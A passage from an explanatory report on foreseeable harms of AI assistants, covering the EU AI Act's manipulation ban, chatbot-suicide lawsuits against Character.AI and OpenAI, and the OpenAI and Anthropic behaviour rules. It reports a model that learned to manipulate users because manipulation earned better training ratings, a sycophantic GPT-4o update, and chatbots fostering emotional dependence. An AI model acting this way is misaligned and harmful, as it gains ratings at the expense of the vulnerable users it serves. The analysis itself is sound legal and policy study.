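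In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's autonomy or objectively aims to do so, even if no human meant it to. The guidelines don't bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation gets better ratings in training, as happened with the model that Williams and colleagues trained. If that model were a product in Europe and encouraged a dependent user to keep drinking, its developer could not defend itself by saying that it had only wanted satisfied customers.

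The ban would help the planning officer less. Beginning an accurate reply with her Mondays may change her decision, but it would be hard to show that this appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed one. The guidelines also permit persuasion that is done openly and respects people's ability to choose. Most side effects an honest adviser can foresee, such as fear before an operation, fall outside the ban for the same reason.

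Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft's requirement of harm in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that manipulation can do damage gradually, without any single event being serious enough to count. The final text makes this problem worse by requiring the harm to be significant, though it helps that harm to a group now counts. An assistant that makes a million people slightly less willing to apologise to their friends would probably still be legal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* criticised the draft for leaving its central terms undefined. The final Act doesn't define manipulation either, so much depends on guidelines that the Commission can change.

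The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the deadline for choosing an authority to enforce the ban, and by the end of 2025 no member state had announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a). Regulators had more success with older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for breaking privacy rules.

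### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

American courts have had to consider foreseeability more directly, in cases brought by bereaved parents. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he killed himself. As Gervais and Nay describe the case, Garcia claimed that the companies could have foreseen that vulnerable users, especially children, would come to depend on a chatbot that acted as if it cared about them, and that it wouldn't respond safely when one of them talked about suicide. By their account, she didn't claim that the chatbot meant Sewell any harm.

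The companies replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for creative expression and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. Gervais and Nay treat the ruling as proof that courts can deal with AI systems by looking at design and foreseeability, without asking whether the systems are conscious. That is fair, but the ruling is weaker evidence about what was actually foreseeable, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true. Gervais and Nay also warn against reading too much into it.

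A jury may never decide the matter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

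Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the case is still going. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes their description of his death as the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

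Garcia argued that a careful company would have foreseen the danger to users like her son. The Raines go further and allege that OpenAI had information about Adam himself. They say that its automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. If this is true, the danger was foreseen in this report's sense, at least by OpenAI's software. Whether a company knows what its software has flagged is a harder question, and the case may depend on the answer.

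In October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its protections. They say it once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in 2024 told them to stay in the conversation. Their lawyers said this changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. There can be good reasons for the newer instruction, since a refusal also has foreseeable effects on someone in despair. To prove intentional misconduct, the family would need to show more than that OpenAI picked the wrong policy.

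OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. TechSpot quotes its answer to the court, which attributes the harm partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, and notes that OpenAI's terms of service forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide. These arguments fit together awkwardly, because a company that bans a use has presumably foreseen it, and American product law generally expects manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarises a better argument, OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. This is evidence that OpenAI took some care, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable.

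OpenAI could also argue that Adam's own act broke the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide this way, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a special duty to look after the person. The expectability principle from *Novus Actus and Beyond* counts against this argument, because the more clearly Adam's messages showed what he was going to do, the less his act would break the chain between OpenAI's conduct and his death.

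No court has resolved any of this, and the most recent steps have been procedural. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused all of them until a new judge could take over. The lawyers who asked for the grouping call ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users" and also blame its memory, flattery and round-the-clock availability. In August, the new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

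*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private lawsuits from October that are likely to join the group, and separate lawsuits by the attorneys general of eight states. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they weren't. To prove that, a state can compare the company's promises with what it knew, without having to trace a particular death to a particular reply.

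Foreseeability is harder to establish when the user harms someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he was planning. If his messages contained no hint of the attack, this is a strong defence, much stronger than it would be in Adam Raine's case.

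### What OpenAI tells its models

Courts decide who pays after harm occurs. Before that, developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules show which effects a company expects its assistant to take into account.

In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, which included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI explained that the assistant should aim to inform people, not influence them. In its example, a user insisted that the Earth is flat. The assistant was supposed to state the scientific consensus once and, if the user persisted, say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

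Taken literally, this rule was impossible to follow, because informing people also influences them. On a more generous reading, it barred the assistant from trying to lead users to a particular conclusion but allowed any influence that came from informing them. Even that was too strict, because declining to take a position on the shape of the Earth doesn't respect anyone's reasoning. The rule also didn't cover side effects.

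In February 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a rule called "Don't have an agenda", in a chapter on seeking the truth together with the user. The rule forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints selectively. An assistant that opened with the planning officer's Mondays in order to make her resign would be using selective emphasis and would break the rule, even if every sentence was true. It would not break the rule by opening with them because she had mentioned them, even if it foresaw that she would resign.

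Other parts of the Model Spec do cover effects the assistant doesn't intend. The February 2025 version included a rule against sycophancy ten weeks before the GPT-4o update, which shows that a written rule achieves little if training rewards the opposite. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, whatever the purpose of that language. This section would give some protection to the writer whose dialogue the assistant praised if she began to drift away from her group. No section specifically covers the smoker's fear or the planning officer's resignation.

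### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic relies less on separate rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to care about their long-term flourishing. It also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, as the planning officer's case shows.

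Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". By this definition, an assistant that doesn't try to influence someone can't manipulate them, however predictable the effect. Anthropic therefore agrees with the philosophers who think that manipulation has to be intentional. But if training had taught Claude to flatter people because they like it, Claude might flatter them without trying to influence them, and the rule against manipulation wouldn't apply.

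The constitution covers such effects in its discussion of harm. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly rather than help someone else cause it. None of these factors depends on Claude's aim, so a foreseen side effect counts in full if it is likely and serious. Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, so the writer could depend on Claude for spelling but perhaps not for her confidence.

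Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what someone asked it to do. In its example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does so because the client told him to. Anthropic also treats direct harms as worse than harms that come about through someone else's free choice, such as a burglary by someone who took a locksmith's class.

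In the planning officer's case, these two distinctions have opposite effects on Claude's responsibility. She asked for advice, but she didn't tell Claude which fact to put first. Users hardly ever do, so choices of order, emphasis and tone are nearly always Claude's own, and the higher standard ought to apply to them. But Claude is a less direct cause of her resignation, because the decision to resign is hers. How much this reduces Claude's responsibility should depend on how well it can predict her decision. If Claude has good reason to think that a particular opening will lead her to resign, her free choice is a weaker excuse for using it.

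Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same message and to choose the reply that is best for the whole group. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should refuse some requests because they are so dangerous, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would let them do little harm.

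The same reasoning applies to side effects. Suppose that 1,000 people send the planning officer's message, and that 50 of them feel so low that a blunt reply about money would do them serious harm. The blunt reply is worth 10 points to each of the other 950 and −60 to each of the 50, which totals 9,500 − 3,000 = 6,500. A gentler reply, which first asks how they have been lately, is worth 9 points to each of the 950 and 5 to each of the 50, which totals 8,550 + 250 = 8,800. Claude should send the gentler reply, although it is slightly worse for 95% of the people. If only 5 of the 1,000 felt so low, the blunt reply would score higher, with 9,650 points against 8,980.

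An assistant that reasons like this can't excuse a harm by saying it knew nothing about this particular user, because it was supposed to allow for people like her. To do that, it needs to know roughly how many of them there are. Claude has to guess, because it can't see the other 999 conversations while answering one. Anthropic can study them, as it did for its research on personal guidance. If Claude assumes that 5 people in 1,000 are at risk when the real number is 50, it will send all of them the wrong reply, and Anthropic is the one that can find out.
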